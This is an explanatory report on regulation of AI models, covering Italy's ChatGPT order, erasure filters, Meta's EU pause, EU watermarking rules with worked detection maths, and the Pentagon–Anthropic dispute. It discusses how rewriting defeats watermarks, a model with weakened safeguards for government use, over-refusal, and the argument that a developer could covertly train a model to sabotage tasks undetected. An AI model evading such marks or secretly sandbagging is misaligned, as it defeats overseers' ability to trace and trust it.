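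The Garante and OpenAI met by video on 5 April, and OpenAI then sent letters offering to cooperate. On 11 April, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) listed nine conditions, the first seven of which OpenAI had to meet by the end of the month. The replies below come mostly from Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that closed the investigation.

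| The Garante's demand | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Explain to users and non-users how it trains models on their data | Published a notice on training and a fuller privacy policy |
| Let people, including non-users, object to training on data obtained from others | Put a form online for people in Europe |
| Let people correct false statements about them, or have the data erased if correction is technically impossible | Took erasure requests and said it was still researching correction |
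| Show the notice before registration and to returning users | Added links to the home, login and sign-up pages, and a window for returning users |
| Stop citing a contract as the basis for training on users' data | Chose legitimate interests |
| Let users object to training on their chats | Offered an opt-out form |
| Ask every user's age and keep minors out | Refused under-13s; let those aged 13 to 17 in if they said a parent had agreed |
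| Plan real age verification, to start by 30 September | Hired Yoti, an age-checking company |
| Run an information campaign agreed with the Garante | Gave a newspaper interview and bought space in two papers, without agreeing the content first |

ChatGPT returned on 28 April. The Garante had referred in its order to excluding minors altogether, but it accepted a looser age gate. It did not accept OpenAI's publicity campaign and later fined the company partly over it.

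Some of the measures in the right-hand column would have existed anyway. Since ChatGPT's launch, users had been able to keep their chats out of training by writing to the support team, and from February 2023 they could also use an online form. OpenAI's lawyers had started documenting a legal basis in January. OpenAI also says it had sent a letter of commitments before the order of 11 April, so the demands did not come entirely from the Garante.

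The evidence is much better for two other changes, an opt-out for non-users and an age check at registration. OpenAI confirmed at a hearing that non-users had no way to opt out until the Garante intervened. It also had no age check at registration, and the Garante found no sign that it had considered one before the April order. OpenAI insisted that Italian law did not require age verification and that it had complied voluntarily, but it did so to get its service back.

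### Italy, Europe or everywhere

The Garante asked OpenAI to offer most of the tools "at least" to people connecting from Italy, which left OpenAI to decide whether to offer them elsewhere. OpenAI opened the objection form to people across Europe but used the Yoti age checks only in Italy. Users there could prove their age with an identity document, a credit card or a selfie. Software estimated age from the selfie with an average error of 1.79 years, which is accurate enough to tell an eight-year-old from an adult but not a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old. ChatGPT's minimum age is 13. Yoti passed only the result and a session number to OpenAI.

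On 25 April 2023, three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI gave users worldwide a setting that turned off chat history and kept those conversations out of training. The timing suggests that the Italian case played a part. OpenAI evidently had a commercial reason to offer more privacy too, since on the same day it announced a business subscription that would exclude customers' data from training by default.

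Italy alone can't have given OpenAI much incentive. ThePrint reported OpenAI's complaint that the eventual €15 million fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, which puts that revenue at less than €1 million. The risk that other countries would copy Italy probably mattered more. Europe's data protection authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT on 13 April, two days after the Garante's list.

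Age checks eventually spread. In September 2025 OpenAI announced a system that would estimate users' ages from how they used ChatGPT. A few weeks earlier, the parents of an American teenager who had died by suicide had sued the company, and the lawsuit is a far more likely cause than the Italian order from two years before.

### The model that came back

None of the nine demands required OpenAI to retrain or withdraw GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI mostly changed web pages, forms and the sign-up process. A person's objection could change the data used for later models, but only by a tiny fraction. OpenAI told the Garante that over 99% of its pre-training data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a large free archive of web pages, and that it could not exclude personal information from the start because a model needs it to learn how language works.

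OpenAI described measures that affected the models. It left websites that mainly collect personal information out of the training data, and it trained the models to refuse requests for private details about anyone who isn't a public figure. However, it said it had taken most of these measures before 30 March 2023. OpenAI had an interest in saying so because it was defending itself against a charge of negligence, but if it was right, the order can't have caused them.

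Of the Garante's demands, the one for correction or erasure most directly concerned the model's behaviour. The Garante wanted ChatGPT to stop making a false statement about a person who complained, and left the method to OpenAI. A safeguard that achieves this is a direct effect of the order, and it concerns something close to honesty.

Whether the order also directly changed the model's weights depends on how OpenAI corrects false information about people. In April 2023 OpenAI said such corrections were technically impossible for the time being. By November it said it would correct a falsehood through further training where it could, and otherwise stop the person's information from appearing in answers. Further training changes the weights to meet a regulator's demand, which would contradict even the narrow claim that politics never directly changes a model's dispositions. But OpenAI has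 given no figures for how often it has corrected a model this way, and it may be rare.

### Why a model can't simply forget someone

Suppose a chatbot says that Anna Rossi, a fictional accountant in Turin, was convicted of fraud. The model generates this claim one token at a time, with the relevant weights together determining how likely each possible next token is, rather than looking up a record about her. If news stories in the training data often mention accountants alongside fraud trials, the model may give "convicted" a high probability even though no document said Rossi was convicted, in which case there is no false source to delete.

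If there is a false source, removing it from the training data leaves the existing model as it was. In each training step, the program takes a batch of text *x* and works out how the model's errors on it would change with each weight. It then adjusts the weights slightly:

new weights = *w* − *η* × *g*(*w*, *x*)

Here *w* stands for the current weights, *g* for the direction that would increase the errors, and *η* for the step size. Adding the same adjustment back would not exactly undo the effect of the article about Rossi, because every later step started from weights that the article had already altered and would have been slightly different without it. The only exact way to remove the article's influence is to go back to a copy of the model from before the article and repeat the rest of the training, which for a frontier model can take weeks or months of computing for one complaint.

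Developers can try to correct the model with further training instead, by showing it examples in which Rossi has no criminal record. This may fix the answer to "Who is Anna Rossi?" but not to "Which accountants in Turin have committed fraud?", because a model that has learned a fact in one form doesn't reliably apply it in others. A heavy correction may also damage answers about other people called Rossi, accountants or Turin, because the same weights help to produce them, and nobody can check every possible question for either problem.

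An output filter blocks the name or the statement without changing the model. OpenAI told the Garante that it honours erasure requests by keeping the information out of ChatGPT's answers and filtering it from the training data of future models.

Filters are quick and easy to add, but imprecise. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. These included Guido Scorza, a member of the Garante's board, and David Mayer, a name OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake. The filters blocked a name for everyone who shared it, but a description of the person that avoided the name could still get through.

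The list of names suggests that defamation claims were a second cause. It included Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely said that he had gone to prison for bribery. Even without the GDPR, OpenAI would have needed a way to stop the model from discussing particular people.

For the person concerned, erasure is also a poor substitute for correction. Rossi might want a chatbot to say that she is an honest accountant, but she can only get one that won't discuss her.

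### A fine that lasted sixteen months

The Garante announced its €15 million fine against OpenAI on 20 December 2024. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described it as the first GDPR fine over generative AI. OpenAI also had to pay for a six-month information campaign on radio, television and the internet and in newspapers.

The Garante found that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 data breach to it, had not chosen a legal basis for training before ChatGPT's launch, had told people too little about how it used their data, had not checked users' ages and had mishandled the first information campaign. OpenAI replied that it had released ChatGPT as a research preview and that the GDPR applied only once Europeans discovered it and began to use it as a service. The Garante answered, reasonably, that whether the law applies depends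 on what a company offers, not on who happens to find it. OpenAI also said that nobody had complained or tried to exercise their rights between the launch and the order. That is weak evidence that nobody minded, because non-users had not been told that OpenAI was using their data.

OpenAI's Irish subsidiary became the company's recognised EU base on 15 February 2024, so the Garante left the two questions that mattered most for the models to the Irish authority. These were whether legitimate interests can justify training on personal data at all, and whether ChatGPT's false statements breach the accuracy principle. The Garante kept jurisdiction over the violations that it considered to have ended before 15 February.

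On 18 March 2026 a Rome court annulled the whole decision because the Garante should have handed over those violations too. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together. Under that opinion, any case still pending when a company sets up its main EU office passes to the authority there. The Garante argued that this covered only continuing violations. The judge replied that the EDPB had described such cases as "mainly" continuing ones, which implies that there are others, and that an authority can't decide the merits first to settle whether it has jurisdiction. Other national authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

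The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law, and it did not annul the order of April 2023, which OpenAI had obeyed long before. The fine and the second campaign no longer apply. When asking the Garante for leniency, OpenAI said that the measures it introduced after the 2023 intervention had become part of how the company works. OpenAI did introduce the non-user form and the age gate. The threat of losing access for a few weeks changed OpenAI's practices more than the largest penalty the Garante imposed.

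### Whether the weights are personal data

OpenAI argued at its hearing that personal data is "dematerialised" once it is turned into tokens for training. This is a bad argument because tokens can be converted back into the exact original text. A better argument would be that the finished weights are not a store of text. That is largely true, but models can still reproduce some passages word for word, as the copyright cases showed with novels and song lyrics.

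In December 2024, at the Irish authority's request, the EDPB issued an opinion on whether AI models trained on personal data are anonymous. It said the answer depends on the model. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance that someone could extract that data from it or obtain it through queries is insignificant, considering all the means people are reasonably likely to use. Otherwise the GDPR continues to apply to the model itself.

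The opinion accepts that legitimate interests can justify training if the company passes the usual test, and it counts safeguards such as an easy opt-out in the company's favour. It also warns that an authority may order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to erase the data or even the model. Such an order would be about the most direct way for a political institution to affect a model's weights, but no European authority is known to have issued one against a frontier model.

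Like the Munich ruling on song lyrics, this approach gives developers a reason to reduce memorisation during training. It also favours developers who keep their weights private, since users can't remove the models' output filters.

### Meta's eleven-month pause

Meta planned to start training its models on European users' public Facebook and Instagram posts in June 2024. The campaign group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, and on 14 June Meta paused the plan at the request of the Irish data protection authority. Brazil's data protection authority stopped similar training in July and allowed it again at the end of August, after Meta promised clearer notices and an easier way to object. Brazil's law resembles the GDPR, and its regulator made much the same demands as those in Europe.

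The pause's effect on Meta's models is hard to detect. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, but its pre-training data ended in December 2023, so the pause came too late to affect that stage. Llama 4, released in April 2025, is more likely to have been affected. Meta says that its training data included public posts from Facebook and Instagram, and European users' posts were off limits at the time. Their absence may have made the model slightly worse at handling European slang or questions about local affairs. But Meta had plenty of other text in European languages, and nobody has published a comparison of versions trained with and without those posts.

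The effects on release are easier to see. Meta said in June 2024 that without local data it could offer Europeans only a "second-rate experience", and it held back its assistant, Meta AI. It launched the assistant in the EU in March 2025 with text features only and a model that it said had not trained on EU users' data, so a launch was evidently possible without that data. Meta also refused to license the image-reading models of Llama 3.2, and then all of Llama 4, to people and companies based in the EU. It had earlier blamed unpredictable European regulation for its decision to withhold such models. No regulator had asked for these restrictions, which were at most an indirect effect of regulation. Meta was campaigning for looser rules at the time and had a reason to draw attention to the drawbacks of regulation.

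Meta began training on Europeans' posts on 27 May 2025, four days after a court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request to stop it. The company used adults' public posts and comments and their conversations with Meta AI, but not private messages. The Irish authority reported that Meta had improved its notices, simplified the objection form, given people more time to use it, and added filters to the training data and the output. These changes closely followed the authority's recommendations and gave Europeans a choice that most of Meta's users elsewhere did not have. Objections were most effective if made before 27 May, because Meta could then leave the person's posts out from the start, while a later objection could only keep them out of future training.

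## The EU marking rule and watermarks in chatbot text

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that generate content to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. In response, Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed how their systems pick words.

### What the law and the code require

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. As far as the technology allows, their methods must work reliably, hold up when someone alters the content and be compatible with other companies' tools, though the law makes allowance for cost and for the limits of each type of content. Systems that assist with standard editing, such as correcting grammar, are exempt. Providers whose systems were already on the EU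 market had until 2 December to comply. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) reports that these systems included most of the chatbots people were using in the summer of 2026.

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published in June, specifies marking methods, which the article leaves open. For image and audio files, it calls for two layers: digitally signed metadata attached to the file and an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. Text that people copy and paste can't carry metadata, so the code allows a watermark alone for it. Developers must watermark any free-form text longer than 200 tokens, even though watermarks are less reliable near that length than in very long texts. To compensate, developers may restrict the detector to verified experts.

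Signing the code is voluntary, but it saves work. According to the European Commission, signatories can rely on the code's measures throughout the EU, while other companies have to convince each national authority that their own methods are adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July and 266 by 18 November, 103 of them as providers, according to the European Commission's list of signatories (2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Meta, which had refused to sign the separate EU code that contains the copyright chapter. DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list, but Article 50 still applies to any system they offer in the EU.

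### How a text watermark works

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around it draws one at random. A watermark uses a secret key to influence that draw. In the simplest scheme, a program combines the key with the preceding token to select half the vocabulary to favour. It then raises the model's raw scores for the favoured tokens by a fixed amount, which multiplies their weight in the draw.

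Suppose the text so far is "The weather today was cold and", and the program doubles the weight of favoured words. With invented probabilities, the choice might change like this:

| Next word | Normal probability | Favoured? | Probability with the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 40% | Yes | 53% |
| overcast | 40% | No | 27% |
| windy | 10% | Yes | 13% |
| wet | 10% | No | 7% |

The chance of a favoured word rises from a half to two thirds. At the next position the preceding word is different, so the program splits the vocabulary again, and "grey" may now be unfavoured. As a result, no word is unusually common in the text as a whole, and readers don't notice the watermark.

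The detector doesn't need the model. It uses the key to recreate the split at each position and counts how often the writer chose a favoured word. Someone writing without the key should do so about half the time. In 200 words the expected count is therefore 100, with a variance of 200 × ½ × ½ = 50. If the detector finds 130 favoured words, the result is

z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

standard deviations above chance. A text written without the key would score that high about once in 75,000 times.

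The same proportion of favoured words is much weaker evidence of a watermark in a short passage. In 40 words, 65% is 26 favoured words, which gives z = 6/√10 ≈ 1.9, and chance alone produces a count at least that high about one time in 25. For a text of *n* words, of which a share *s* is favoured, z = 2√*n* × (*s* − ½), so if the share stays the same, a text has to be four times as long to double the score.

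This calculation treats the words as independent, which they aren't if a phrase recurs. The same word after the same context always gets the same result, so a repeated phrase could raise the score by accident. The version that *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) tested therefore counts each combination of context and word only once.

Predictable text, such as arithmetic, quotations and much computer code, carries little of the watermark's pattern. After "2 + 2 =", a model gives "4" nearly all the probability, so doubling the weight of another number makes almost no difference.

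### The methods behind Claude and ChatGPT

The scheme above slightly changes the model's probabilities, which can make its writing a little worse. Anthropic chose a method that it says leaves the probabilities unchanged. According to its *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the key and the last few words replace the random number that would otherwise pick the next word. The company compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice, where the moves are as varied as before but anyone who knows pi can later recognise them.

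Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. SynthID-Text chooses each word through a tournament. It draws several candidates from the model's probabilities, uses the key and the preceding tokens to give each a value, and picks the candidate with the higher value in each pairing. For example, the values in a single pairing might be 0 or 1 with equal probability, with ties broken by a coin toss. Averaged over all possible keys, both candidates are equally likely to win, so a word that had a 40% chance of being chosen still has one. But when the two candidates are different words, the winner has a value of 1 three times out of four, compared with half the time in text without the watermark. The detector looks for this surplus of 1s. When one word is nearly certain to come next, both candidates are usually that word, which leaves no surplus to detect.

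*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) points out that SynthID-Text also has a stronger setting that does alter the probabilities. Anthropic's description fits the milder setting, but the company has not disclosed its settings.

When a key fully determines each choice, the same prompt can produce nearly the same answer every time. OpenAI's method, textGrain, limits this by letting the key control only a fixed fraction of the randomness in each choice. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) describes the steps. The system uses the key and the earlier tokens to sort the vocabulary into groups and generate several sets of random scores for them. At each position, it picks one set and makes the high-scoring groups more likely, as far as the limit allows. It then chooses a group and picks a word within it according to the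 model's own probabilities. The increases and decreases in each group's probability balance out across the sets of scores, so on average every word keeps its original probability.

More varied answers give the detector less evidence. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee compared textGrain with Gumbel-max, a scheme by the former OpenAI researcher Scott Aaronson in which the key determines every choice. For an unedited text of 10,000 tokens, and ignoring constant factors, their result means that Gumbel-max remains detectable until the model's chance of choosing a word other than the most likely one falls to about 1 in 10,000. For textGrain, the limit is about 1 in 100. They attribute the gap to the way OpenAI built textGrain. Some loss is unavoidable, though. *TextSeal2* (2026) proves that a watermark that preserves the model's probabilities cannot yield more evidence per token than the randomness it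 removes.

OpenAI reports that textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures for the comparison. The mathematical result doesn't contradict this, since it concerns a different competing method and very long texts. OpenAI has published a technical report and plans to release the code, so outsiders know more about its method than about Anthropic's version of SynthID-Text.

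### A watermark that OpenAI already had

OpenAI could have marked ChatGPT's text years earlier. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had had a watermark and detector ready for about a year but was divided over releasing them. In a survey, almost 30% of ChatGPT users had said they would use it less if it had a watermark. The Verge, in *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, described the dilemma as one between acting responsibly and protecting revenue. OpenAI also gave less commercial reasons at the time: people could remove the mark, even a low error rate would produce many false accusations at ChatGPT's scale, and detection could most affect non-native speakers, who rely more on AI to write.

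All of those problems remained in October 2026, when OpenAI announced text watermarks for ChatGPT. Two months before the deadline for existing systems, it added a note to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) saying that it was expanding marking to text in the EU "to comply with the EU AI Act". Anthropic had given the same reason in August.

A company has an obvious motive to blame the EU for an unpopular feature, so these statements need other evidence, which OpenAI's handling of images and audio provides. The company began adding provenance metadata to images in 2024, added watermarks to images in May 2026 and to audio in July, and let the public check both. It didn't limit these marks to Europe. With text, OpenAI waited until the law required marking, then made it the default only where the law applies. That difference is hard to explain without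 the law.

Google is the main counterexample. It has watermarked text in its Gemini chatbot since 2024, before the obligation took effect. However, the AI Act became law that same year, and Google may have been preparing for it. Anthropic might eventually have followed Google's example, but it had no known plan to watermark text before the rule.

The law probably mattered most because it applied to everyone. If OpenAI alone had marked its text, some of those reluctant users could have switched to a rival. Inside the EU, its rivals now have the same duty. This resembles the alignment-tax literature's idea of using coordination to get developers to accept the disadvantages of building aligned systems, except that Article 50 also specifies what developers must do. OpenAI already had a working system that it wasn't using, so a lack of science had not held it back.

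### Everywhere or only in Europe

In August, Information Age expected both companies to mark text worldwide. Only Anthropic did.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot and coding tools | Marks text worldwide | Marks text for eligible users in the EU |
| Access for developers | Marks text worldwide | Offers marking worldwide for select models, off by default |
| Reason for the choice | Has no durable way to limit marking by region | Wants room to learn from use and feedback |
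| Detector | Open to eligible organisations and some businesses | Open to approved researchers and expert organisations |

Anthropic's explanation is practical. As with the June export order, Anthropic often can't tell who is using Claude through other companies' software, and a customer in Texas may be writing for readers in Spain. A regional limit would also be hard to maintain once people forwarded the text. Anthropic has promised to keep looking at alternatives.

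OpenAI's choice suggests that a regional limit is workable, at least for a company's own apps. OpenAI avoided the problem for developers by letting them choose "how watermarking fits their transparency obligations", as Rijo quoted the company in October 2026. If a Spanish start-up builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model and never turns the setting on, OpenAI will not mark its text. The start-up may then have to mark the text itself, because Article 50(2) applies to providers of AI systems and not just to the company that trained the model. This arrangement is easier for OpenAI's customers, but it makes it more likely that some text will go unmarked.

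Each choice also has commercial consequences. OpenAI can leave text unmarked by default in most of the world, which may have kept the users in its survey from leaving. Anthropic gave its users no way to opt out, and Nemecek and colleagues cite press reports of people cancelling their subscriptions in protest.

Claude users in Brazil and Japan get watermarked text because of a European law that didn't require it for them. Article 50 directly requires marking in the EU by specifying the property that the output must have. Its effect in Brazil and Japan is indirect, because Anthropic decided that one version for everyone was easier. Marking outside the EU could end quickly if Anthropic found a reliable way to separate its markets.

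### Tests of quality and detection

Many users feared that the watermark would make Claude's answers worse, especially in code. Google compared watermarked and ordinary answers across nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no significant difference in users' ratings. Anthropic reports that its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but it has not published figures.

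Nobody outside the companies can repeat those tests, because neither company has released matching answers with and without the mark. Nemecek and colleagues instead ran the public version of SynthID-Text on two models with downloadable weights. In prose, the watermark made no more difference than generating the answer again with a different random seed. In code, one model's share of correct answers fell by three percentage points, while any loss in the other was too small to measure. The detector did little better than chance on code.

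The users who worried about code quality were therefore partly right, but a stronger objection would have been that the mark is useless in code. These results are for the general method, and Claude's version might perform better or worse, particularly since Anthropic says it doesn't apply the mark where a program needs an exact term.

The available figures for OpenAI's system come from the company. Rijo reports that the detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, and in about 95% of those twice as long. OpenAI set the detector to flag 1% of unmarked passages by mistake. The detector did substantially worse on mathematics, as one would expect from text that leaves little choice of words. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that heavy rewriting or translation greatly weakens the mark.

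A detector that wrongly flags only 1% of human passages can still produce a large share of false accusations when most of the writing it checks is human. Suppose a university checks 10,000 passages of 200 tokens, of which ChatGPT wrote 500. At the reported rates, the detector would correctly flag 400 of these and wrongly flag 95 of the other 9,500, so nearly one in five flagged passages would be human writing. The university could require stronger evidence before flagging a passage, but it would then miss more of the passages ChatGPT wrote.

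This is the best argument for keeping the detectors away from the public, and OpenAI cites both missed watermarks and false positives as its reasons. But with access restricted, hardly anyone can use the information the law was supposed to provide. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and schools among those who may apply, but not ordinary readers who wonder about a product review. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, reports that Aaronson was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

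Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking what the mark reveals. Anthropic says the mark can't identify a user or organisation. But if a company secretly gave each customer a different key, it could trace a text by finding the key that matched, without adding anything else to the text. Nemecek and colleagues note that no outside test can detect whether a company does this. There is no evidence that Anthropic does, and tracing individuals would raise questions under data protection law, but users currently have to rely on the company's word.

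### Proofread and translated text

Anthropic's watermark can appear in text that a person wrote and Claude only edited. Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, argues that this marks the kind of assistance the law exempts. Anthropic applies the watermark as the model generates words, when the software can't distinguish a new essay from a corrected one.

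The complaint is weaker for simple proofreading than the title suggests. When Claude copies out someone's paragraph, the next word is nearly always certain, so the watermarking key has almost no effect on it. Only the corrections leave a choice of words, and a handful of them will rarely be enough for the detector to find a watermark. Anthropic makes the same point, but also warns that proofread text can carry a detectable mark.

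Translation is a much better example for the critics. If a Portuguese engineer writes a report and has Claude translate it into English, Claude chooses every word of the English version. The detector can correctly detect Claude's involvement, but an employer may wrongly conclude that Claude did the thinking. Such mistakes are likely to affect people writing in a second language more than others, which was one of OpenAI's concerns in 2024.

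A publisher can print an article written entirely by AI without telling readers, provided that a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This exception covers only the label for readers, which is a separate duty from the machine-readable mark. But readers would need access to a detector to benefit from the mark. Mike Masnick argues in a Techdirt essay that the burdens of the rule fall mainly on people who use AI properly. That is plausible because, unlike an honest user, someone determined to deceive has a reason to rewrite the text.

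### Traceability and alignment

A watermark doesn't make a model more truthful or change what it is supposed to refuse. Instructions for poisoning someone are just as dangerous with a watermark as without one. Traceability is a separate benefit, much as a printer's name in a pamphlet shows who printed it without improving its contents.

Watermarking still bears on misuse, because some harms depend on passing off a model's words as a person's, as when someone floods a public consultation with invented letters. The code's drafters had such harms in mind and mention impersonation, fraud and manipulation at scale. If a detector helps officials discard the letters, the system is harder to misuse in this way than before. Disclosing a text's origin is also a kind of honesty, although the disclosure comes from the system and reaches only people with access to the detector.

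Traceability is best treated as a separate good that can contribute to one alignment outcome, resistance to misuse. How much it contributes is unknown, because nobody has shown that watermarks have reduced fraud or manipulation, and a determined offender can rewrite the text or use a model that doesn't add a watermark. Under the broad definition, the marking rule still directly affects a safeguard that applies to almost every sentence the system writes.

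The rule does not change the model's weights, because the watermark is applied when each token is picked, after the model has calculated the probabilities. But Hale (2026) writes in *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable* that researchers have reported that watermarking can make it less predictable whether a model follows its guardrails. The rule might therefore also affect which requests a chatbot refuses.

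## US government procurement and the limits set on AI models

A government can also influence AI through what it buys and the terms it sets. In early 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its last limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused, and the Trump administration banned its products and declared the company a risk to national security. A separate order, from July 2025, concerns the political slant of the models that federal agencies buy.

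### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of the lawsuits that followed. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were already looser than those for the public. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

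In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

Anthropic gave different reasons for its limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It thought Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, given the harm a mistake might do. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. If the models became reliable enough, the first reason would disappear, but the concerns about surveillance would remain and might become more pressing.

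Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required the clause in all the department's AI contracts on 9 January 2026. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

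Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk.

### What was in the contract and what was in the model

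Since March 2025, Anthropic has supplied the Pentagon with Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. These models have different safeguards from the public version of Claude.

| Layer | Public Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model to follow human values and intentions | Separate models that, by Anthropic's account, refuse less when handling classified material |
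| Real-time safeguards | Detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene | Record risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Standard restrictions | Fewer restrictions, but including the two disputed limits |

The two disputed limits existed only in the usage policy. The district court called them purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. If Amodei had signed the Pentagon's clause, Anthropic would not have had to change the model's weights or classifiers. Claude Gov might have declined some tasks because of its training whether or not he signed.

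Claude Gov is much better evidence that a buyer can change a model. Its real-time safeguard is weaker than the public version's because it can't block anything. Its training probably differs too. When Anthropic announced the models in June 2025, it said that they "refuse less" when working with classified information and that it had built them based on feedback from government customers. Anthropic didn't explain how it reduced refusals, but the fact that it made separate models suggests further training rather than just a different filter.

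Fewer refusals don't necessarily make a model less aligned. A public chatbot that declines to summarise a document stamped "secret" may be preventing a leak, but the same refusal is a malfunction when the user is an intelligence analyst cleared to read it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a similar problem in 2025, when the commercial model it was using refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work, but Lin doesn't say whether they changed a filter, the model or the agency's access.

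Anthropic would have had little reason to build Claude Gov without national security customers, so their buying power almost certainly caused the change. Whether the effect was direct depends on what they asked for. If officials asked for a model that refused less when given classified documents, they specified the behaviour and left the method to Anthropic, so the effect would be direct and would probably extend to the weights. If they only complained that Claude was not useful enough, Anthropic chose the remedy, and the effect would be indirect. The public accounts of customer feedback fit both possibilities. The change came long before Hegseth's ultimatum, while the two sides were cooperating.

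### A supply-chain risk under two laws

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws that define the term differently. One, section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader and covers manipulation by "any person". Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts and has won one case and lost the other.

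The government's justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

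Lin suspended the section 3252 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors on 26 March, and ruled against all three on 27 August. The technical evidence was one-sided and showed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude model after delivering it to the Pentagon. The model doesn't change by itself, and updating it requires training a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and based its case instead on not trusting the company.

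Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She pointed out that on 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract to say "I think we are very close here". Officials also kept discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model for cybersecurity. They would have been unlikely to do either if they had feared sabotage.

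On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the 2018 law required no bad motive, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). In response to the point about delivered models, the judges reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use the same version forever.

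A developer could train a future model to avoid certain military tasks, and tests might miss it. This is a better argument than the one about a hidden off switch, because Anthropic does train new models. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reports that government lawyers at a July hearing called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them like physical hardware. But the argument applies equally to OpenAI and Google, which also train new versions of models that nobody fully understands. Anthropic differed in openly refusing a contract term, but a company that planned to interfere secretly would do better to accept the term.

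Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a related objection in her dissent. She read the law as aimed at deceptive acts, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential term, not because of the company's views on AI safety. The two courts therefore applied different laws and also disagree about the government's motive.

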